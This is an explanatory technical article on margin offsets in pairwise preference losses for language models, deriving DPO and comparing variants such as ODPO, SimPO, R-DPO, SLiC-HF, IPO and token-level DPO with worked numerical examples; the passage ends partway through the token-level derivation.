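# Margin offsets in pairwise preference losses: token-level DPO and the methods around it

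## Preference pairs, the reference model and the DPO loss

A pairwise preference loss trains a language model on comparisons. Each example holds a prompt and two responses, one of which a judge preferred, and training raises the model's score for the preferred response relative to its score for the rejected one. The best-known such loss is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Several later methods subtract a margin, or offset, from the difference in scores. This offset can be a constant or reflect how much better the preferred response is. In token-level DPO (TDPO), it is computed from the model itself as the difference between two KL divergences, each of which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point along one of the two responses. Some offsets keep the model near that starting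 point and others drive it away, depending on the algebra of the DPO loss.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

In the standard recipe, developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples of the task. They then sample two responses to each prompt from that model and ask people which is better. Each comparison gives a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Many researchers instead reuse public datasets or replace the human judge with a model. For example, *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) sampled five responses per prompt and paired the highest and lowest rated by a scoring model. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) classes DPO as an offline method, meaning it learns from data collected beforehand.

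To turn such labels into a training signal, most of these methods use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a judge preferring y⁺ to y⁻ is

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Equal rewards give a preference probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding 100 to both rewards changes nothing because only the difference enters the formula, a property the DPO derivation depends on.

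A preference label records only which response was preferred. In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) object that the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that one response is preferred to another, but not how strong that preference is. Training therefore treats a pair whose rejected response contains toxic text the same as a pair whose responses barely differ in quality.

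### Reward minus a price for drift

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses the pairs to fit a separate reward model and then trains the language model to produce responses that score well under it. The language model in training is the policy, π. A frozen copy of the model from which training starts is the reference model, ref. The objective is to maximise

average reward − beta × KL(π ‖ ref),

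where the average runs over prompts and over responses that the policy itself generates. The second term charges the policy for moving away from the reference, and beta sets the price. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text on which it learned, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

The KL divergence between two distributions is an average of the log of their ratio, and its value depends on which distribution supplies the weights. Forward KL averages log(ref/π) under the reference model. Reverse KL, the one in the objective above, averages log(π/ref) under the policy. Suppose that there are only two possible tokens, that the reference gives them probabilities (0.5, 0.5) and that the policy gives them (0.8, 0.2). Then, with natural logarithms:

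- forward KL = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2) = 0.223
- reverse KL = 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = 0.193

The two numbers are close here, but the gap grows as the policy becomes more extreme. At (0.99, 0.01) forward KL is 1.61 and reverse KL is 0.64. If the policy gives the second token zero probability, reverse KL rises only to log 2, about 0.69, while forward KL becomes infinite because the reference still gives that token half its weight. The usual labels reflect this difference. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls reverse KL mode-seeking because it allows a policy to concentrate on a few likely outputs, and forward KL mass-covering because it penalizes a policy for dropping anything the reference would produce.

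### From the objective to the DPO loss

For any given reward, the objective has an exact solution. Define

π*(y|x) = ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y)/beta ) / Z(x),

where Z(x), the partition function, is the sum of ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y)/beta ) over every possible response, so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective for a single prompt turns it into beta × log Z(x) − beta × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL term is never negative and vanishes only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

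For example, suppose the reference assigns probability 0.5 to each of two responses, their rewards differ by log 4 (about 1.39), and beta is 1. The optimal policy multiplies the reference's odds by 4, which gives (0.8, 0.2), the same policy as in the KL example. With a beta of 0.1, the multiplier would be 4 to the tenth power, roughly a million, because a smaller beta penalizes drift from the reference less.

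The formula is of little direct use, because nobody can sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues turn it round and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = beta × log( π*(y|x) / ref(y|x) ) + beta × log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so beta × log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. Losing this term does not matter, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy.

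What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can evaluate. Put the policy in training in place of the unknown π*, and call beta × log( π(y|x) / ref(y|x) ) the implicit reward of a response. The reward gap d is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and the DPO loss for one pair is

−log σ(d).

Minimising the DPO loss fits the policy to the preference labels much as one would fit a classifier, without a separate reward model or sampling during training.

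Each gradient step raises the log-probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻, with a strength proportional to beta × σ(−d). As *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes, every pair starts with a gap d of zero and a weight σ(−d) of one half, because the policy and the reference are then the same model. The weight falls to 0.12 when the gap reaches 2. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can make the model degenerate. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) tracked the weight while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on public dialogue data, and found that it stayed fairly high early on, then declined and levelled off.

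DPO's first controlled test used film reviews. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb reviews, had it continue the openings of reviews, and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, so they could measure reward exactly. They made 22 training runs with DPO and several other methods, setting beta for DPO at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and recorded reward and KL from the reference every 100 steps. The reward–KL frontier is the curve showing the best reward at each level of divergence. DPO's frontier lay above that of PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, even when PPO had access to the true reward. The task is small, but both Amini and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues reused it to test their own offsets against DPO.

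### The general loss and two meanings of "margin"

Most of the variants fit one formula:

loss = −log σ(d − m).

Here m is the offset, and setting it to zero recovers DPO. The offset changes the gradient weight to σ(m − d), and changes nothing else as long as training treats m as a fixed number. If m depends on the policy and training also differentiates through it, the direction of the update changes too. Amini and colleagues write the subtracted offset as Δ, Zeng and colleagues write it as δ, and Meng and colleagues use a constant γ.

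The word "margin" is more awkward, because authors use it for both d and m. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call d the "reward margin" in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. Qu and colleagues even use the letter m for the reward gap before it is multiplied by beta. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) calls that same quantity the implicit reward margin and pairs it with an explicit reward margin from a separate reward model. Meng and colleagues instead use "target reward margin" for the constant they subtract, and Winata and colleagues follow them in their notation table. Zeng and colleagues plot a third quantity as the "margin", the absolute difference between two KL terms.

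From here on, "reward gap" means d, while "margin" and "offset" both mean m. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) make the same distinction in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*.

### The offset already inside DPO

In one sense DPO has no offset, since m is zero. That is true only because the reward gap already includes the reference model. Regrouping the four log-probabilities, as Chen and colleagues do, gives

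d = beta × log( π(y⁺|x) / π(y⁻|x) ) − beta × log( ref(y⁺|x) / ref(y⁻|x) ).

The first term depends only on the policy. The second is beta times the reference model's log ratio for the pair, and it enters the loss in the same place as an offset. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, describe it as a constant for each example that the reference model determines entirely. Standard DPO therefore has no offset when the scores are implicit rewards, but has an offset of beta times the reference log ratio when the scores are reference-free. This distinction matters when comparing DPO with SimPO, whose scores involve no reference model.

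The DPO loss retains little of the KL penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) states that the KL constraint enters implicitly through the reference model, which is correct for the derivation. In the loss itself, however, the reference model contributes one number per pair, and no training step computes a divergence. Two policies that assign the same probabilities to y⁺ and y⁻ receive the same loss on that pair, however much they differ on every other response.

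The sign of the built-in offset varies from pair to pair. When the reference already favours the preferred response, the offset is positive and the policy has to favour that response even more strongly. When the reference favours the rejected response, the offset is negative and the loss can become small while the policy still favours the rejected response. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a beta of 1. The reference log ratio is −3, so the reference gives the rejected response about 20 times the probability of the preferred one. Training has raised the policy's log ratio to −1, which still makes the rejected response 2.7 times as likely. The reward gap is now 2, so the gradient weight is only 0.119. Without the reference term it would be 0.73.

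Yuan and colleagues call this "premature satisfaction" and remedy it by replacing a negative reference log ratio with zero. Whether it is a fault depends on what the reference is for. The ideal policy under the KL-regularised objective need not rank every pair correctly. Chen and colleagues show that its odds in favour of y⁺ equal the reference's odds times (α/(1 − α)) to the power 1/beta, where α is the share of raters who prefer y⁺. If 80% of raters prefer it and beta is 1, the multiplier is 4, which is too small to overturn odds of 20 to 1 the other way. At a beta of 0.1, the multiplier is about a million, which easily reverses the ranking. A policy that stops short of the correct ranking may therefore be optimal under this objective, at least when beta is large.

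In practice, models fall well short even of that ideal. Chen and colleagues found that public preference-tuned models give the preferred response the higher probability on fewer than 60% of pairs in common datasets. They attribute much of the shortfall to DPO's difficulty in reversing the reference's rankings. Cha and Cho go further and describe a vanishing gradient on pairs whose preferred response the reference finds very unlikely. That seems overstated for the start of training, when the policy equals the reference and every pair's gradient weight is one half. The weight shrinks only after the policy has shifted substantially toward the preferred response.

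Pairs with a negative built-in offset are common. Yuan and colleagues found that the reference log ratio was negative for about 45% of pairs in the training part of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, even when the reference model had already been trained with SimPO. Length probably explains some of this, because preferred responses tend to be longer, as Chen and colleagues point out, and a longer response has a lower total probability.

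### The methods in order

Rafailov and colleagues released DPO in May 2023. In February 2024 Amini and colleagues published DPO with an offset (ODPO), in which m grows with the difference in quality between the two responses. In April 2024 Zeng and colleagues published TDPO, which rederives the loss token by token. The partition functions no longer cancel as simply, because the tokens in the two responses follow different preceding text. Removing them leaves an offset made of sequential KL divergences, which are sums of next-token KL along each response. SimPO followed in May 2024, dropping the reference model and subtracting a constant. In October 2024 Wu, Wang and colleagues presented *AlphaDPO*, which interprets SimPO's constant as the log ratio of an implicit reference model and adds a term that varies from pair to pair with the policy's current probabilities. In September 2026 Khorasani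 and colleagues combined a margin for preference strength with a learned scale for each prompt.

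## What subtracting a margin does to the loss and to drift from the reference

Subtracting a positive margin m from the reward gap d means a pair needs a larger gap to reach the same loss. DPO scores every response relative to the reference model, so a larger gap usually means more drift from it. How much more depends on beta, the shape of the loss, and whether the margin always favours the labelled winner or changes sign when the label does.

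### The gradient weight

The loss −log σ(d − m) has derivative −σ(m − d) with respect to d, so subtracting a fixed margin m changes DPO's gradient weight from σ(−d) to σ(m − d).

| Reward gap d | Weight at m = 0 | Weight at m = 1 | Weight at m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

A badly misranked pair already has a weight near one, so the margin hardly changes it. The largest relative change is on pairs that the model ranks correctly. At a gap of 4, a margin of 2 makes the weight 6.6 times as large, and the factor approaches e² (about 7.4) as the gap grows. With a positive margin, training therefore continues to widen gaps that plain DPO would have almost stopped widening. A negative margin makes the weight shrink at a smaller gap.

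With the logistic loss, training on a pair continues after its gap d reaches the constant m, even though m is usually called a "target margin". The pair's weight at d = m is one half, the same weight DPO gives every pair at the start of training, and it stays above zero at any finite gap.

### When raters disagree

If every label on a pair points the same way, the logistic loss has no minimum at any finite gap, with or without a margin. Disagreement among raters creates one. Suppose that 80% of labels favour response A over response B, and let D be the implicit reward of A minus that of B. The loss always subtracts m in favour of whichever response the label names as the winner, as SimPO's constant does. The average loss is then

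−0.8 × log σ(D − m) − 0.2 × log σ(−D − m).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.8 × σ(m − D) = 0.2 × σ(m + D), which is a quadratic equation in exp(D). Its positive solution is

exp(D) = ( 3 + √(9 + 16 exp(−2m)) ) / ( 2 exp(−m) ).

At m = 0 this is 4, the odds in the labels. Dividing D by beta gives the log-ratio gap, which is how far the policy's log odds between the two responses must move from the reference's. The last two columns use a beta of 0.1.

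| Margin m | Optimal reward gap | Preference probability σ(D) | Log-ratio gap | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 80% | 13.86 | 1 million times |
| 1 | 2.154 | 90% | 21.54 | 2.3 billion times |
| 2 | 3.107 | 96% | 31.07 | 31 trillion times |

With a margin of 2, the implicit rewards under the Bradley-Terry model predict 96% agreement among raters when the labels have only 80%. For this 80–20 split, the optimal gap approaches m + log 3 as m grows, so each further unit of margin adds almost a full unit of gap. The gap grows proportionally more when raters are more evenly divided. For a 60–40 split, a margin of 2 raises the optimal gap from 0.41 to 1.40, slightly more than DPO assigns to an 80–20 split. For an exact tie, the optimal gap stays at zero because the gradients of the two loss terms cancel there.

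The extra gap moves the policy further from the reference. If these are the only two responses, the reference gives each a probability of one half, and beta is 1, then the optimal policy's reverse KL from the reference rises from 0.19 at m = 0 to 0.36 at m = 1 and 0.52 at m = 2.

Preference datasets usually hold one label per pair, so few pairs have an 80–20 split. The calculation still applies loosely, because a model that generalises treats many similar pairs alike, and their labels conflict.

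### Offsets that change sign with the label

Now let the offset be a difference between two scores, m = h(y⁺) − h(y⁻), where h depends on the prompt and the response but not on the policy. If a rater reverses the label, the offset changes sign too. Write M for h(A) − h(B). The average loss for the 80–20 pair becomes

−0.8 × log σ(D − M) − 0.2 × log σ(−(D − M)).

This is the ordinary DPO loss with D − M in place of D, so its minimum is at D = log 4 + M. The optimal gap is 2.386 with M = 1 and 0.386 with M = −1. The offset moves the optimum by exactly M whatever the split, even for a tied pair. A margin that always favours the labelled winner cannot move the optimum for a tied pair.

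Such an offset amounts to a different reference model. Moving h inside the logarithm gives

beta × log( π(y|x) / ref(y|x) ) − h(x, y) = beta × log( π(y|x) / ( ref(y|x) × exp(h(x, y)/beta) ) ).

Training with the offset is the same as training plain DPO against a reference whose probabilities have been multiplied by exp(h/beta) and rescaled to sum to one. The rescaling factor is the same for both responses, so it cancels. The two losses are equal for every policy, and so are their gradients. The policy stays tied to the reweighted reference rather than the original, and its distance from the original can grow or shrink depending on whether h favours the responses that the labels favour.

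A constant margin generally cannot take this form, because it keeps its sign when the label flips. It can if each response in the dataset appears in only one pair. Setting h to m for every winner and to zero for every loser then makes the constant a signed offset, with a reference that already favours each winner by a factor of exp(m/beta). The distinction matters when the same response, or one the model treats as similar, wins some comparisons and loses others.

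Length-regularised DPO (R-DPO) is an example of a signed offset. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, wanted to stop DPO from producing ever longer responses, so they subtracted a length penalty α|y| from the reward in the KL-regularised objective, where |y| is the response's length in tokens. Solving for the reward, as in the DPO derivation, then adds α|y| to the earlier expression, and the loss for a pair becomes −log σ( d + α|y⁺| − α|y⁻| ). In our notation, m = α(|y⁻| − |y⁺|) and h(y) = −α|y|.

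The plus sign in front of α|y⁺| is correct for a length penalty, because the length term accounts for part of a longer winner's advantage and leaves the policy less to learn from that pair. With α = 0.01, a winner 100 tokens longer than the loser has an offset of −1 and a starting weight of 0.27, while a winner 100 tokens shorter has an offset of +1 and a starting weight of 0.73. Reversing the sign would train the model to write longer responses. With the same α and a beta of 0.1, R-DPO multiplies the reference's probability for a response by about 0.90 for every token the response contains.

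Park and colleagues tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with dialogue and summarisation data. Preferred dialogue responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, yet plain DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. The length term brought the average length much closer to that of the starting model. Win rates judged by GPT-4 rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summarisation, but neither change was significant.

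Their KL measurements bear more directly on drift. Length-regularised runs at a low beta matched the average length of plain DPO runs at a beta of 0.5, with win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summarisation. The length-regularised runs also had significantly higher KL divergence from the reference. The length term held the model near a reference that favours short answers, and a model can stay near that reference while moving further from the original.

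### Losses that stop at the margin

Whether a margin acts as a target depends on the shape of the loss. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat preference training as binary classification and write a family of losses as f(d), where d is the gap between winner and loser and f is a convex function that slopes downward at zero. DPO uses the logistic function, SLiC-HF the hinge max(0, 1 − d), and identity preference optimization (IPO) the square (d − 1)². When the policy can separate winners from losers perfectly, the logistic loss drives the gap toward infinity. The hinge goes flat once the gap reaches the margin, and the square rises again beyond it.

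SLiC-HF came out in May 2023, the same month as DPO. For each pair, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, minimise

max( 0, δ − log π(y⁺|x) + log π(y⁻|x) ) − λ × log π(y_target|x).

The hinge has a weight of one while the log-probability difference is below δ and zero after that. It contains no reference model. The last term limits drift by keeping up the probability of a target text, which is either a human-written summary from the fine-tuning data or the best-ranked sample from the starting model. Zhao and colleagues chose this term over a KL penalty partly because it doesn't require a second copy of the model in memory.

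Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1 and trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarise Reddit posts. Training on ranked samples from the starting model converged. When they trained directly on human comparisons of other models' summaries, the hinge loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer and the run did not converge. Its best checkpoint still beat the human-written summaries 83% of the time according to a learned ranking model, against 45% for the starting model and 86% for the best run on ranked samples. They suspect that text from other models caused the failure to converge. A hinge stops training on each pair once that pair meets the margin, but this does not guarantee that the model as a whole stops changing.

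Later descriptions of SLiC-HF often give a different loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, applies the hinge to DPO's implicit rewards, which include the reference model, and implements it with the "hinge" option in TRL, a widely used training library. In the original loss, a δ of 1 requires the preferred response to be 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. But with implicit rewards and a beta of 0.1, a threshold of 1 requires the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one to rise by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, from their value under the reference model.

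IPO comes from Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Their objective replaces the reward with the probability of beating a response from a fixed comparison policy, minus τ times the KL from the reference. For a dataset of pairs, the loss is

( log-ratio gap − 1/(2τ) )².

Training moves the gap toward 1/(2τ) from either side, and overshooting raises the loss as much as falling short by the same amount. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, which multiplies the reference's odds by about 150. Plain DPO at a beta of 0.1 multiplies them by about a million on the 80–20 pair, and the multiplier has no upper limit on a pair with unanimous labels.

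The difference is clear when we compute the optimal gap at several levels of agreement. Here the hinge and square losses use the same unit target as Tang and colleagues, and the hinge loss, like the others, uses implicit rewards.

| Labels favouring A | Logistic, m = 0 | Logistic, m = 1 | Hinge | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.15 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | 1 or more | 1 |

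With the hinge loss, the optimal gap equals the margin for any majority of labels, however slim, so it doesn't reflect how strong the agreement is. With the squared loss, the optimal gap is the target multiplied by the difference between the two shares of labels, so it grows with agreement but never exceeds the target.

A fixed target has drawbacks too. *Margin Adaptive DPO* points out that IPO sets the same target for every pair, which amplifies the signal from pairs that differ little in quality and weakens it for pairs that differ a lot. Chen and colleagues found another problem, which arises because IPO measures the gap relative to the reference. If the reference's log ratio for a pair is below −1/(2τ), a policy that reaches zero IPO loss still ranks the pair wrongly. In the earlier example, the reference log ratio is −3. A target of 5 moves the policy's log ratio to +2, which corrects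 the ranking, but a target of 2 moves it only to −1, and any further increase would raise the loss.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) says that IPO's quadratic loss regularises the model on a finite dataset, where DPO does not, because it discourages log ratios from straying far from the reference's. This is true of ratios between responses, but *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO does not control how far the probability of any single response moves. Both responses in a pair could lose 99% of their probability without changing the IPO loss.

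Bounded losses have less of an advantage in experiments than the algebra might suggest. In a controlled test, Tang and colleagues varied beta and the length of training, and found that performance rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. The trade-off was similar across the losses, although the best beta differed considerably. Results on a summarisation task were similar after tuning. So a loss that stops at its margin may mainly need a different beta, at least on tasks of this kind.

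### How the margin and beta interact

Write g for the log-ratio gap, so that d = beta × g and the logistic loss is −log σ(beta × g − m). The weight σ(m − beta × g) equals one half at g = m/beta. As g grows, the weight falls from 0.88 to 0.12 over an interval 4/beta wide, centred on that point. So m/beta sets how far the policy moves before the weight falls, and beta alone sets how abruptly it falls. A margin of 1 moves the midpoint by 10 at a beta of 0.1 and by 100 at a beta of 0.01, so the same m can be mild or extreme depending on beta. If m and beta increase with their ratio fixed, the loss divided by beta approaches a hinge with its corner at g = m/beta.

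Beta also affects the size of each update. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) separates the two roles. The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to g is −beta × σ(−beta × g), and the leading beta acts like a learning rate. Kruzhilov interprets the beta in the loss as the weight on the KL penalty divided by the noise in the raters' judgments, two quantities that preference data alone cannot separate. A smaller beta should therefore allow more drift, as is usually assumed, but it also slows the training that would produce the drift.

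To work out the net effect, Kruzhilov supposes that training effectively stops on a pair once the size of this derivative drops below some tolerance t. For plain DPO that happens at

g = log(beta/t − 1) / beta.

If beta is at most 2t, the policy never leaves the reference, because even the first gradient is too small. The gap reached is largest when beta is about 4.6t and declines as beta increases further. Kruzhilov found this pattern when training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, with plain stochastic gradient descent. Among the four values of beta in the main comparison, the model barely moved at the smallest, and the final KL per token peaked at 0.83 for a beta of 0.002 and was 0.54 at 0.01.

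A margin fits into the same calculation. Setting beta × σ(m − beta × g) equal to t gives

g = ( m + log(beta/t − 1) ) / beta,

so the margin adds m/beta to the gap at which training stops. It also strengthens the first gradient from beta/2 to beta × σ(m). With m = 2, the range of beta in which nothing happens shrinks from 2t to about 1.1t. Some of the benefit of a margin at a small beta could therefore come simply from larger updates, which a higher learning rate would also supply.

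Most practitioners will not see the dead zone because they train with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradient and so cancels a constant factor of beta. Kruzhilov calculates that this cancellation works at the usual beta values of 0.01 to 0.2, and the slowdown reappeared under AdamW only at values around a millionth. The shift by m/beta remains under either optimiser because it comes from the curve's location, not its scale.

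Loss curves can mislead even without a margin. The DPO loss depends on beta and the log-ratio gap g only through their product, so a run with half the beta and twice the gap has the same loss. Kruzhilov trained two models on UltraFeedback, one with a beta of 0.01 and the other with a beta of 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses nearly coincided, but their KL from the reference differed about threefold. Their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to instructions, differed by about 14 percentage points. A margin makes losses harder to interpret because it raises the loss on every pair even when the policy has not changed.

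His remedy is to divide the loss by beta and subtract a constant:

(1/beta) × log( (1 + exp(−beta × g)) / 2 ).

The change leaves the minimum where it was, but beta no longer multiplies the gradient. With learning rates matched to account for this, eight paired runs on HelpSteer3 showed no significant difference in quality from standard DPO. This is expected, since the change is meant to make beta easier to interpret and tune.

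Qu and colleagues adjust beta for a different reason, to stop the gradient weight from decaying, which a positive margin also does. LSC-DPO computes the average reward gap in each batch and multiplies beta by exp(−η × (average gap − target)). When the average gap is above the target, beta falls and the weight recovers. The adjustment is locally stable as long as η times the target is between 0 and 2.

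On AlpacaEval 2, LSC-DPO raised the length-corrected win rate from DPO's 19.2% to 22.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and from 17.2% to 22.1% for a Qwen3 model of the same size. Preset beta schedules, which used no feedback, reached at most 20.3% on Llama. These results are decent evidence that keeping the weight up can help, but weaker evidence about drift. With a fixed target, the rule moves beta toward target/g, so the reward gap can stay constant while the log-ratio gap g keeps growing.

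In the same comparison, the losses that stop at their margin did poorly. On Llama, IPO reached 8.6% and the hinge loss 10.1%, barely above the 6.8% of the model before preference training, while R-DPO reached 19.5%. Tuning may explain part of this, since the best beta differed so much between losses in the experiments of Tang and colleagues.

### How large should the margin be?

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, use learning theory to study the size of the margin. They ask whether a model with nearly the lowest training loss in its class also misranks nearly the smallest share of pairs. For plain DPO, they prove that there is no useful guarantee of this if there are pairs of responses, such as near-synonyms, that every model in the class scores almost identically. A model that gives both responses in such a pair the same score has nearly the best possible loss on that pair but may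 still rank them wrongly.

Mohri and Zhong's positive result uses the fact that a misranked pair has a gap of zero or less, so with a margin m its logistic loss is at least log(1 + exp(m)). The share of misranked pairs therefore cannot exceed the average loss divided by this minimum. An average loss of 0.2 guarantees at most about 29% misranked pairs at m = 0, and at most about 9% at m = 2. However, a loss of 0.2 is harder to reach with the larger margin, and their bound accounts for this with a separate term, the approximation gap.

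Their conclusion that a margin is necessary for consistency seems too strong. The inequality also holds at m = 0, so driving the DPO loss to zero forces the ranking error to zero, contrary to their abstract. A margin doesn't resolve the near-synonym case either, because if no model in the class can separate the two responses, the approximation gap is close to one and the bound again allows any ranking error. They also prove that plain DPO is consistent on a finite set of pairs with non-contradictory labels, provided the model can scale up its scores without limit.

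The bound does yield a formula for the best margin. Suppose that K is the largest score difference the model can produce, measured as a log-ratio gap, and that ε is the amount by which training misses the lowest achievable loss. In reward units, the best margin is approximately

m = beta × K + log( ε / (beta × K) ).

The derivation assumes a logistic loss, a model class that can rank every pair correctly, a margin that is large but close to the cap, and an ε that stays the same as the margin changes. With beta × K = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 5.4, and solving the underlying condition without the last approximation gives 6.1. Mohri and Zhong add that the best margin can lie slightly above or below the cap, but the approximation they use holds only well below it. If ε exceeds beta × K, the bound falls toward one as the margin grows, which is uninformative because the share of misranked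 pairs can never exceed 100%.

For language models, whose scores have no fixed cap, they recommend the largest margin that stable training permits. That advice follows from a bound on ranking errors, which has no KL term and so does not penalize drift from the reference. The bound also assumes there is no disagreement like that in the 80–20 example, where a larger margin widens the gap between A and B without improving their ranking.

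Experiments support using margins that vary between pairs. Structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO) subtracts a multiple of the semantic distance between the two responses, always in favour of the labelled winner. On UltraFeedback with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it ranked 70% of the most ambiguous test pairs correctly, against 65% for SimPO and 59% for DPO. A Qwen2.5 model trained with SA-DPO won 58.5% of comparisons with its DPO counterpart, according to an automatic judge.

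A smaller test in the same work is harder to reconcile with their explanation. They trained on 100 pairs of nearly identical responses, where SA-DPO's margin is small, and report that DPO's loss stalled at 0.17 while SA-DPO's reached 0.003. They interpret this as DPO forcing a preference between synonyms and SA-DPO requiring less separation. But plain DPO has no margin, and adding a positive margin can only raise the loss at any given gap. SA-DPO's lower loss must therefore come from a larger gap. SA-DPO is meant to avoid artificial separation, yet their figures show that it separated these near-synonyms nearly four times as much as DPO did, with a gap of about 6.3 against 1.7.

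## Where token-level DPO's offset comes from

Zeng and colleagues derived TDPO's offset by repeating DPO's argument one token at a time, rather than choosing it as a design feature. The offset arises because they value an unfinished response by how well the reference model would complete it. Another derivation from the same month assumes that the optimal policy completes the response, and arrives at plain DPO.

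### Tokens as actions

The derivation treats text generation as a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions in reinforcement learning. The state s is the prefix, which consists of the prompt and the tokens written so far. The action is the next token z, which earns a reward R(s, z). Appending z to the prefix gives the next state s′, so transitions are deterministic. A response's total reward r(x, y) is the undiscounted sum of its token rewards.

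Suppose that some policy μ will write the rest of the response. Then:

- Q_μ(s, z) is the expected reward from adding z to s and letting μ continue.
- V_μ(s) is the average of Q_μ(s, z) over tokens drawn from μ.
- A_μ(s, z) = Q_μ(s, z) − V_μ(s) is the advantage, or how much better z is than μ's average choice.

The whole derivation uses one small example. Every response has two tokens, first a or b and then c or d, and the reference gives each option a probability of one half. The response ac has a reward of log 4 (1.386), ad has a reward of 0, and bc and bd each have a reward of log 2 (0.693). If the second token is sampled from the reference, the average reward is 0.693 after either a or b, so neither first token has an advantage. After a, however, c has an advantage of +0.693 and d has an advantage of −0.693.

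### The objective for a single token

At each prefix, Zeng and colleagues maximise

average of A_ref(s, z) over z drawn from π − beta × KL( π(·|s) ‖ ref(·|s) ).

The penalty is a reverse KL, as in DPO. The objective follows trust region policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning method that improves a policy in limited steps. To support this objective, "Token-level Direct Preference Optimization" proves that if a new policy's average advantage, measured under the old policy, is at least zero at every prefix, then its expected reward is at least as high as the old policy's.

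The prefixes come from the preference dataset, not from text the policy generates. *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same relaxation in another token-level method, because the original problem is hard to solve: the policy's choices also determine which prefixes it reaches. With a fully flexible policy, the relaxation does not change the solution to the one-token problem, because each prefix can be solved separately.

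That answer has the same form as DPO's:

π₁(z|s) = ref(z|s) × exp( Q_ref(s, z)/beta ) / Z(s),

where Z(s) is the average of exp( Q_ref(s, z)/beta ) over tokens drawn from the reference. Using Q in place of A makes no difference, because V_ref(s) is the same for every token. The policy π₁ is a one-step optimum: it picks the next token well on the assumption that the reference model writes everything after it. In the example with a beta of 1, it gives (0.8, 0.2) to c and d after a, and one half to every other option.

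### From preferences to advantages

The Bradley-Terry model needs the difference between two total rewards, so the next step is to write a total reward in terms of advantages. A token's reward is the value of taking it minus the value of the prefix it leads to, R(s, z) = Q_μ(s, z) − V_μ(s′). Adding this up along a response and regrouping the V terms gives

r(x, y) = V_μ(x) + sum of A_μ(s, z) over the tokens of y,

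because nothing is left to earn after the end of the response. Both responses start from the same prompt, so V_μ(x) cancels. The preference probability is therefore σ of the preferred response's summed advantages minus the rejected response's.

Zeng and colleagues present this as an equivalence between the Bradley-Terry model and the regret preference model. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) introduced the regret model to explain how people compare short stretches of an agent's behaviour. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the stretch with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues give a counterexample in which one car speeds toward a brick wall but has not hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher reward so far, but most people would prefer the second. Their model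 instead scores a stretch by its regret, which is minus the sum of the optimal policy's advantages. In a grid-world task, regret predicted human choices better than summed reward did.

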